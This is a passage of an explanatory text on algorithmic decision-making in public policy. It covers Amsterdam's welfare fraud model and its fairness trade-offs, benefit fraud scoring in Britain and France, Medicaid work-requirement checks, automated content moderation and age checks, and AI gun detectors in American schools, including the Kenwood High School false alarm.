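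Under the city's existing practice, a caseworker screened each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check would send fewer applicants to investigators, and that investigators would find more errors among those it did send. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection by catching mistakes before paying out any money.

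The model gave each application a score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used a type of algorithm that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model by nationality:

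| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on them were more often wrong. These results are a real example, from a welfare office, of the conflict between definitions of fairness that Chouldechova proved.

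The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly, and thought the measure in the last row put too much weight on efficiency. That choice is defensible, but it can still leave blameless foreigners more likely to be investigated than blameless Dutch applicants. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the others. If the city had wrongly flagged 10% of each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would have faced a 19% chance of investigation and a blameless foreigner a 25% chance. The city also admitted that deciding which past cases had been "worth investigating" was partly subjective, so even the difference between 53% and 40% may reflect what earlier investigators thought of foreigners.

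To correct the model, the data scientists gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. This removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants in tests. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other people.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at choosing them. One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but not explained why the bias had changed direction.

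The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It says the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the tests for bias were inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison, while the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody can be very confident about which method was better. The journalists have detailed results from the pilot to support their reading, and their account and the city's agree that the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

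### What the recipients' council objected to

Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from groups that represented them. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, after more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate and infringed people's rights. It also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control over such systems.

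The developers removed age and some other characteristics and continued. The advice was mainly that the city shouldn't be doing this at all, but they had treated it as a list of faults to fix. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, because feelings about the benefits system were too strong. He was probably right. The disagreement was about how a city should treat people who ask it for money, so improving the model did little to satisfy those who didn't want one.

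Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that she and her colleagues were "being informed" rather than asked. She wanted them to discuss what kind of profiling they considered justified. She later worried that the careful procedures had hidden the fact that they never had that discussion.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Here elected politicians did eventually debate a system, and they rejected it before it had done much damage. The safeguards worked, although the model's failure made the decision easy. If the pilot had gone well, the politicians would have had to decide whether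 to adopt a more accurate system despite recipients' objections to having any such system.

Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, though its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said this was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, of the Participation Council, agreed that the old method discriminated and said the council had always thought so. Its members were more concerned about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the constant demand for documents. The city can do only so much about the atmosphere of suspicion because national law requires it to punish people who break the rules.

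### Fraud scores in Britain and France

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an automated model to choose housing benefit claims for review. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that two thirds of the claims marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, and that about 200,000 people with legitimate claims had faced checks. The figures came from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which had obtained them.

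The department can reasonably reply that it found errors in a third of the claims it checked, and that random checks would probably have found far fewer. Dutch councils made a similar case for an earlier fraud model. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that they were losing millions of euros a year and that half of 100 people flagged by the software turned out to be cheating. Whether either rate is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged wrongly. Under the threshold rule, two needless reviews for each error found are justified if missing an error is at least twice as bad as a needless review. That might be true when the review is a short form, but it is much less likely when payments stop until the claimant finds a lease from four years ago.

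France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores about half the country's population each month to decide whose benefits to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained older versions of the model and found that a low income, unemployment, living in a poor area, and working while receiving a disability benefit all raised a person's score. The agency says it is looking for overpayments, which are often honest mistakes, and that people whose incomes change from month to month make more of them. That may well be true, but people on low incomes also have to report more to the agency because more of their benefits are means-tested. Complicated rules therefore make them look risky, and the agency then sends inspectors to their homes because of their scores.

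The CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty and 13 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. An audit like Amsterdam's would help both sides, but it would not settle whether France should respond to complicated benefits by inspecting poor people or by simplifying the rules.

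### Checking who works for Medicaid

The largest new test is in the United States. Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes, and most states have expanded it to cover more working-age adults. A federal law signed in July 2025 requires most adults who gained cover through the expansion to either work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours or earn at least $580 each month. Parents of children aged 13 or younger and people who are "medically frail" are exempt. States must start enforcing the requirement by 1 January 2027, unless the federal government gives them more time.

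Supporters of a Medicaid work requirement say that people who can work should contribute in return for public support. Opponents say that most already work or have a good reason not to, and that the checks will mainly remove people who have trouble with the paperwork. Congress debated this publicly and voted, with a forecast from its own budget office that about five million more people would be uninsured by 2034. So the states' software does not replace a political decision on whether to have the requirement.

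Automated checks greatly affect who loses their insurance. Under the law, states must first look for information they already hold or can obtain, and contact the person only if that isn't enough. Someone who gets a notice has 30 days to show that they meet the requirement or are exempt. States are therefore connecting their eligibility systems to wage records, food stamp files and commercial payroll databases such as Equifax's. Federal officials have also tested a tool, in Arizona and Louisiana, that lets people share their payroll records directly.

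A nurse at a large hospital will probably pass the check without knowing it happened, while a cleaner whom several households pay in cash may not appear in any database. A state also has to choose which diagnoses in its medical claims count as evidence of frailty. The shorter the list, the more sick people will get a letter instead of an automatic exemption, and some of them will be too ill to answer it.

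Arkansas's 2018 work requirement for Medicaid showed how much the method of checking compliance matters. The state used its own data to excuse about two thirds of the people affected from reporting, which is a good argument for automation. The rest had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website that closed at night. More than 18,000 people lost their insurance before a federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed residents for a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year and found no increase in employment. They estimated that more than 95% of the people targeted already met the requirement or qualified for an exemption.

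States have a strong case for using software to check who meets the work requirement. About 18 million adults will be subject to it in a typical year, and no state has enough staff to phone everyone affected. Automated checks can also reduce the number of letters a state has to send, so fewer people can lose their insurance by failing to answer one. But good data connections are expensive. Georgia has required work from some Medicaid applicants since 2023, and by early 2025 it had spent about twice as much on administering that program as on medical care, according to the federal Government Accountability Office.

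The law also contains a version of income averaging. A seasonal worker can qualify on average monthly income over the previous six months, so someone who picks fruit all summer can keep their insurance in the autumn. Robodebt used the same arithmetic to take money away, but American legislators wrote the averaging into the law themselves and limited it to a situation where it helps the claimant. They were less specific about people whose work leaves no record. Each state's choice of databases and diagnosis codes, which few voters will ever see, will largely determine how many of these people lose their insurance.

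## Can automated moderation settle what people may say online?

People disagree about which posts social media companies should remove and whether governments or companies should set the rules. German law makes Holocaust denial a crime, for example, while the US Constitution protects it. American courts let companies remove speech that the government could not ban, so a few firms make many of these decisions for users around the world.

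In *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, the media scholar Gillespie (2018) points out that a platform with a billion users contains many communities with incompatible values. He argues that the question of what to allow often has no right answer, except within a particular community or nation that has debated its own standards. But some cases are easy. Hardly anyone defends sharing images of child sexual abuse, and nearly every country bans them.

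### Matching and classifying

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes two main ways that automated moderation works. Matching software checks whether a new upload is a copy of a file that someone has already judged. Classification software estimates whether a post nobody has seen before belongs to a category such as hate speech.

Matching relies on a "hash", a short string of data computed from a file. Changing the colour of one pixel completely changes the kind of hash used in computer security, so anyone could evade the check by adding a border. Moderation systems instead use perceptual hashes, which record features such as shapes or sound frequency patterns, so that similar files get similar hashes. Many platforms use Microsoft's PhotoDNA to compare uploads with a database of known child abuse images. People have already decided what those images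 show, so the software only has to recognise them.

Matching can also be very fast. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those uploads before anyone could see them.

Even when software matches an upload perfectly to a known file, the match doesn't show why someone posted it. YouTube's Content ID can recognise a song, but it can't reliably tell whether a parody is legal. Someone also has to choose which files go into the matching database. The large platforms share hashes of terrorist material, and each applies its own definition of terrorism. Gorwa and colleagues note that Facebook boasted of finding 99.6% of terrorist propaganda itself but reported removals only for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. It didn't say how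 it treated more contested groups, such as Kurdish or Kashmiri separatists.

Classification depends more on interpretation. People label thousands of posts as, say, "toxic" or "not toxic", and a model learns which features go with each label. It then scores new posts, and the company sets a threshold for removing them or sending them to a reviewer. The labels reflect the labellers' views about what counts as an insult, and early models also picked up crude associations. Soon after a Google subsidiary released its Perspective tool in 2017, users found that it rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love führer" 3%.

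Context was a problem for video too, because the same footage can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. YouTube's systems removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in Syria.

### Zuckerberg's promise

In April 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the US Senate about fake news, foreign interference and hate speech on the platform. By The Washington Post's count, he mentioned AI about 23 times in five hours. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Senator John Thune asked about the difficulty of telling hate speech from legitimate political discourse. According to the news agency JTA, Zuckerberg said he was optimistic that within five to ten years Facebook would have AI tools that could grasp "some of the linguistic nuances".

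That answer covered only detection, but Thune had also asked where to draw the line. When another senator, Ben Sasse, asked him to define hate speech, Zuckerberg called it a really hard question. The trade site Telecoms.com headlined its report *Zuckerberg admits he’s nowhere near defining hate speech* (2018).

Zuckerberg's best evidence came from a narrower category, terrorist content. He said that when Facebook removed Islamic State or al-Qaeda content, AI had flagged it before any person saw it 99% of the time, according to NDTV, though critics thought he was exaggerating the company's success. The figure covered only what Facebook removed, so it didn't show how much remained.

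His forecast about the technology has held up well. In March 2026 the company, now called Meta, reported in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its newer systems covered languages spoken by 98% of people online and recognized more slang and coded language. In early tests they caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Better detection has weakened Gillespie's claim that automated moderation may be impossible. But Meta's staff still write the rules, and people still argue about them.

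### Why companies turned to filters

Katzenbach wrote in *Busted* (2019) that no filter could strike a balance between free expression and harmful speech that everyone would accept. In *AI will fix this* (2021), he argues that better technology only partly explains the spread of automated moderation. He also describes a "discursive turn", in which people came to expect platforms to take responsibility for what users post, and a "political turn" towards stricter liability rules. He places both in the tradition of the technological fix.

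Liability rules encourage filtering by making it more expensive for companies to leave unlawful posts up. Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law that the European Union's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced, required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Companies that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million, but the law had no matching fine for removing lawful posts.

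Suppose the risk of a fine makes leaving up an illegal post 19 times as costly to a company as removing a legal one. To minimize its expected cost, the company should then remove any post that is more than 5% likely to be illegal. The law therefore gives companies a reason to remove posts that are probably legal, even though the legislature never has to vote for their removal. The Digital Services Act somewhat weakens this incentive by requiring platforms to explain each removal and let users challenge it.

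Sometimes a government openly decides what to prohibit online and software carries out the decision, so people who object to the rules know which government made them. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it restricted more than 84 million items in Indonesia in the second half of 2024 under the country's rules against online gambling.

### YouTube without its reviewers

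The pandemic created a rough natural experiment. YouTube's software already flagged most of the videos the company removed before any person did, but people normally checked many of its flags and rejected millions of them each quarter. In March 2020, YouTube sent most of its reviewers home and chose to let software remove more videos, accepting that it would make more mistakes. The alternative, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains, was to remove only what the remaining staff could check.

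| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Most of the counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the success rates come from YouTube. YouTube restored about 161,000 videos in the second quarter.

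The true error rate is hard to work out. The restored videos were only 1.4% of those removed, but few people appealed, and 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). People were more likely to appeal if they had a good case, so the 50% success rate probably overstates the share of mistakes. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded.

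YouTube was unusually open about accepting lower accuracy on child safety and extremism in order to remove as much harmful material as possible. It also mostly stopped giving penalty "strikes" for removals that no person had reviewed, so a mistake did less harm to the user. Later that year it brought back human moderators. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said machines lacked people's understanding of cultural context, according to YouGov, citing the Financial Times.

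### Meta turns some filters down

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that its filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. Meta would usually wait for a user to report lesser ones. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* notes that Meta would also require higher confidence before its filters removed a post. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would miss more bad posts as a result.

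Meta had a good reason to cut back. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. It turned off some error-prone systems, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. According to Meta's own *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States fell by half in the first quarter of 2025 and by more than 75% by the second.

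Removals fell sharply too. Meta acted on 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content increased more:

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
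| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but a change in labelling accounts for some of that. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. So narrowing enforcement probably let through more violent content, though the figures don't show how much. The last two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

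The effect on hate speech is harder to judge because Meta relaxed its rules in the same month, for example by allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that threats and hate speech had risen fourfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta's figures can't confirm or refute this because they exclude posts that the new rules permit.

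Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of removals against the company's own policies. In mid-2026 Meta reported "precision" of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong by that standard. Even a system that scored 100% could be enforcing a rule that half of Meta's users think unjust.

Zuckerberg announced the change two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and he cited the election as a sign that people wanted more emphasis on free speech. The EFF, a digital rights group, supported relying less on automated flagging but objected to Meta allowing more anti-LGBTQ speech. A more accurate filter would not have resolved this disagreement, because the EFF and Meta disagreed about what the rules should allow.

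### How much moderation is automatic?

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement explaining each decision to restrict content in the EU. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over a recent six-month period, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

That percentage is a poor guide to how platforms moderate speech. Google Shopping files most of the statements, and nearly all of those concern product listings, as Maynard notes on his blog. The eight largest social media platforms filed about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). TikTok recorded most of its decisions as automated, while X recorded almost none that way.

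However, the platforms may not be counting the same thing. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the data from all eight, and some platforms' database entries conflicted with their own reports. Earlier research had found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation while marking the corresponding database entries as not fully automated. So even with hundreds of millions of public records, outsiders can't say with much confidence how often software alone decides to remove a post.

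In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and won about 30% of the time, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). As at YouTube, the people who complain aren't a random sample, so the overall error rate is probably lower than that.

### Could people do it instead?

Platforms reply, correctly, that no human workforce could review everything their users post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says people produce hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. If the number were 200 billion and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, Meta would need about 750,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. In 2018 it had about 15,000 people working on security and content review, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?* (2018).

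Checking what the software proposes to remove is a much smaller job. If Meta removes three million items a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes about 3,100 people per day. Hard cases would take longer, and reviewers would see a lot of disturbing material. Even so, scale seems to be a good reason to automate the search for bad posts but a weaker reason to automate the final decision.

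Gillespie's more basic objection is that decisions about value and offence should not be automated, whether or not they can be. The 2020 article *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* likewise questions whether platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. The objection seems too strong for spam or copies of known abuse images. For contested speech, though, he's right that the volume of posts doesn't show who should make the rules. Human reviewers don't solve that problem either, since they often spend only seconds on a post and have to apply the company's rules.

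Gorwa and colleagues worry that if automated moderation succeeded, people would stop asking what speech should be allowed online. They give the example of spam filters, which now work so well that hardly anyone thinks about what counts as unwanted email. A "perfectly 'accurate'" moderation system could similarly hide the politics of speech rules, because people would see neither the removed posts nor the reasons for removing them. So far that has happened only in part. Meta's 2025 changes set off a very public argument about its rules, but the company doesn't publish the thresholds that determine how cautiously it applies them.

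### Checking ages

Governments have also recently tried to keep children off services or away from some of their content. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks for pornography and some other harmful material since July 2025. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists age checks among the subjects of a continuing EU investigation into TikTok.

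Platforms can check a user's age by asking for identity documents, inferring it from how the person uses their account, or estimating it from a selfie. Facial age estimation uses a model trained on pictures of people of known age. Age has a correct answer, unlike whether a post is hateful, but the estimates are imprecise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs on visa photos and found that the best average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years a decade earlier. In June 2025 the broadcaster ABC reported preliminary results from an Australian trial, in which the estimate was within 18 months of the person's age in 85% of cases.

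Errors matter most near the age limit. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of two years. A platform could admit anyone who looks 16, or it could demand further proof from anyone who looks younger than 18:

| True age | Estimated as 16 or over | Estimated as under 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 31% | 93% |
| 17 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% below 22, and 16% below 18 |

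At the cut-off of 16, the software wrongly admits 31% of 15-year-olds and turns away the same share of 17-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 18 reduces the share of 15-year-olds admitted to 7%, but 69% of 17-year-olds and 16% of 20-year-olds then have to prove their age some other way. A very cautious platform might set the cut-off at 22, which would turn away 84% of 20-year-olds. How much trouble older users should accept to keep younger ones out is a political question.

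Early results show that the laws changed what platforms do. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts that they believed belonged to under-16s. One child may have had several of these accounts or opened a new one afterwards. The figure also doesn't measure whether children are happier or safer, which was the purpose of the law.

In Britain, downloads of virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply when age checks began. Some people fooled face scans with pictures of a video game character. The BBC found that X and Reddit had hidden some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who had not proved their age. Even with age checks, platforms have to decide whether a war video is harmful to a 15-year-old.

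### Does moderation stand in for a decision?

Hardly anyone disputes the aim of matching known child abuse images, so it fails the first of the four conditions for standing in for a decision, which is that people disagree about ends. Filters for hate speech and political violence clearly meet both that condition and the third, because people disagree about what the filters should achieve and the software acts on one answer.

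The second condition is harder to apply because people disagree about who has the authority to decide. If a company may set the rules for its own service, Meta made that decision openly when it published its standards and changed them in 2025. People who think a legislature should set the rules will say that no such decision has been made. But the US Constitution prevents Congress from settling much of the question by law.

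The fourth condition, that automation makes an open decision seem unnecessary, fits Zuckerberg's testimony better than it fits what he did later. When asked where legitimate politics ends, he pointed to future software, but seven years later he changed the rules himself and defended the change in public.

Australia's age limit doesn't meet the second condition, because Parliament debated and passed it, though the public had only a day to comment on the bill. But the law sets no limit on how many 17-year-olds a platform may turn away for each 15-year-old it keeps out, so platforms decide this when they set the cut-off for their age checks.

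## Do AI gun detectors in schools stand in for a decision on guns?

Americans disagree about whether stricter gun laws would save lives and whether the Constitution allows them. One side wants to limit who can buy guns and which guns they can buy, while the other regards owning a gun as a Second Amendment right and often argues that armed citizens or guards are the best defence against a gunman. UCLA Anderson Review cites a count of more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states that have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. But hardly anyone on either side wants students to bring guns to school, so people who disagree about gun law can still agree to buy gun detectors. Buying them might also spare politicians a decision on the law.

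### What legislatures do after a mass shooting

States make most American gun law. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 laws from all fifty states, covering 1990 to 2014. They compared states that had recently had a mass shooting with states that hadn't. They counted only shootings that killed at least four people, and left out most killings within families and any shootings connected to gangs, drugs or other crime.

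A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Such shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, so legislators reacted to them far more than to other killings. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed.

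The people hired to classify the laws disagreed about nearly half of them, so the analysis of looser and tighter laws covers only 37% of the total. A comparison between states also misses any reaction that is the same across the country, and the data end in 2014. The results still count against the idea that legislatures simply avoid the subject after a shooting, because Republican legislatures often openly decided to make guns easier to own or carry.

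### How the detectors work

Systems such as Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI analyse video from a school's existing security cameras. The software labels the objects in each frame, and if one looks like a gun, it sends the image to a person for review. If the reviewer agrees, the system alerts the police or school staff. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the process supposedly takes less than five seconds. The systems cannot detect a gun inside a bag or under a coat.

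Entry scanners check people for hidden weapons. Evolv's scanner, the best known, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and material of the objects people carry through it. Software is meant to tell a handgun from a phone or keys. If the alarm goes off, a guard usually searches the student's bag.

The American school security industry is worth up to $4 billion, according to Undark, and AI detection is only part of that. Omnilert told the magazine that more than 600 schools use its software. Evolv said its scanners check 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings. Evolv added 70 customers, not all of them schools, in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

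Baltimore County's schools agreed to pay Omnilert $2.6 million over three years, and Baltimore City's schools signed a $5.5 million contract with Evolv, as Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun. Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, is reportedly spending about $20 million on Evolv scanners. An ordinary metal detector costs $10,000 at most.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four Black teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's software flagged an image of him as possibly showing a gun.

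Within two minutes, two school safety officials and a colleague from the police department had looked at the image and cancelled the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the district's rules, the response should have ended there. But the principal had received the alert too, and at 7:17 reported it to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

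According to the students' lawsuit, police arrived at 7:21 in at least six cars. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the lawsuit's version of what followed. Eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found no weapon. One officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem." Allen said later that he had wondered whether the officers were going to kill him.

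The Banner, a Baltimore news site, described the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, though the company had blamed the lighting on the bag. The alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which could have hidden the later message cancelling the alert. The principal said the cancellation was discovered only after the police had finished at the school.

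The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records, so the inspector general couldn't confirm this. The report recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. It also advised staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. This is weak evidence, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for example if its training images showed mostly light-skinned hands. Comparing false alarm rates for Black and white students would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students,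 and checking the software can't show that.

District officials said the system had worked as intended. They had a point, since the software flagged a doubtful image and trained staff correctly rejected it. Omnilert apologised to the students but said, in a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026), that it sends human reviewers anything that could be a gun because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome."

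Omnilert's reviewers may have looked at the image before school staff did. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reports that the district had chosen in 2023 to have the company review alerts. According to the lawsuit, as summarised in Rock 107's *High School Students Sue Over AI System That Flagged Doritos Bag* (2026), the company's reviewers approved this alert and the software's confidence was 90%. If so, Omnilert's reviewers and school staff looked at the same image and came to opposite conclusions.

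The four students filed the suit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. They accuse the police of stopping and searching them unlawfully, the school officials of failing to prepare for false alerts, and Omnilert of negligence. They also quote a text message from the principal to staff, which read "It was a bag of chips" and ended with four laughing emojis. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) reproduces the message.

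Besides damages, the students want a court order barring the use of such systems in the county's schools until there are adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, lists these demands. The court has not yet decided the case.

### Why almost every alert is false

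Very few students bring guns to school, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 students, one of whom has a gun. It detects 90% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the students who don't have one. The chance that an alert is real is

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.001 × 99,999) ≈ 0.9 / 100.9 ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. Improving the detector helps much more in some ways than in others:

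| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.9 | 100 | 1 in 112 |
| Detector finds every gun | 1 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Ten students have guns | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

Even if the detector found every gun, an alert would hardly be more likely to be correct. Cutting false alarms by 90% would help a great deal, but 11 out of 12 alerts would still be false. The last row shows that the same detector's alerts are more likely to be correct in a school where more students carry guns.

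An alert with a one in 112 chance of being real may still be worth acting on. Under the threshold rule, a response is justified if missing a gun is more than 111 times as bad as making that response for nothing. Almost everyone would accept that this condition is met when the response is a safety officer looking at a picture. That is much less obvious when the response is sending armed police to confront a group of teenagers, because an officer might shoot one of them.

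Baltimore County's figures are similar. The district's staff received thousands of alerts in about two years, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The share that turned out to be real guns may be lower still, since staff might also call the police about a replica. But these figures don't mean that the software often makes mistakes. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in the district's schools, so 5,000 alerts in two years would be about one alert per camera every four years.

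The 90% confidence reported at Kenwood would also mislead a principal who took it as the chance that a student was armed. Fewer than one alert in a hundred needed the police, so it's unlikely that nine in ten images with that score showed a gun. The number probably describes how closely the picture resembled the gun images used to train the software.

### Missed guns and found guns

Omnilert's software was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025. Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old student, fired ten shots in the cafeteria in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert told Undark that he had not shown the gun in view of any camera running its software. The school had no metal detectors, which critics of the district say would probably have found the gun. Adults had other chances to intervene too, as the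 school had recently suspended him for threatening a student with a box cutter.

Even a camera that detected the gun might not have saved the victims. If Henderson had drawn it just before firing and the alarm had taken five seconds, he would have had about 12 seconds left to shoot. At Kenwood, the police arrived six minutes after the principal's report. A quick alert could still bring an ambulance sooner and help students elsewhere in a building lock their doors.

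Response drones are now being tested because of this delay. In 2025 Florida's legislature funded a trial of drones from Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, which keeps them in boxes inside schools. After an alarm, pilots in Texas fly the drones at the gunman to distract him or hit him with pepper spray, and the company aims to reach him within about 15 seconds. Drills can test whether the pilots get there that fast, but not how an armed and frightened teenager would react. The pilots also need a reliable alarm, because a false one like Kenwood's could lead them to fly drones at an unarmed student.

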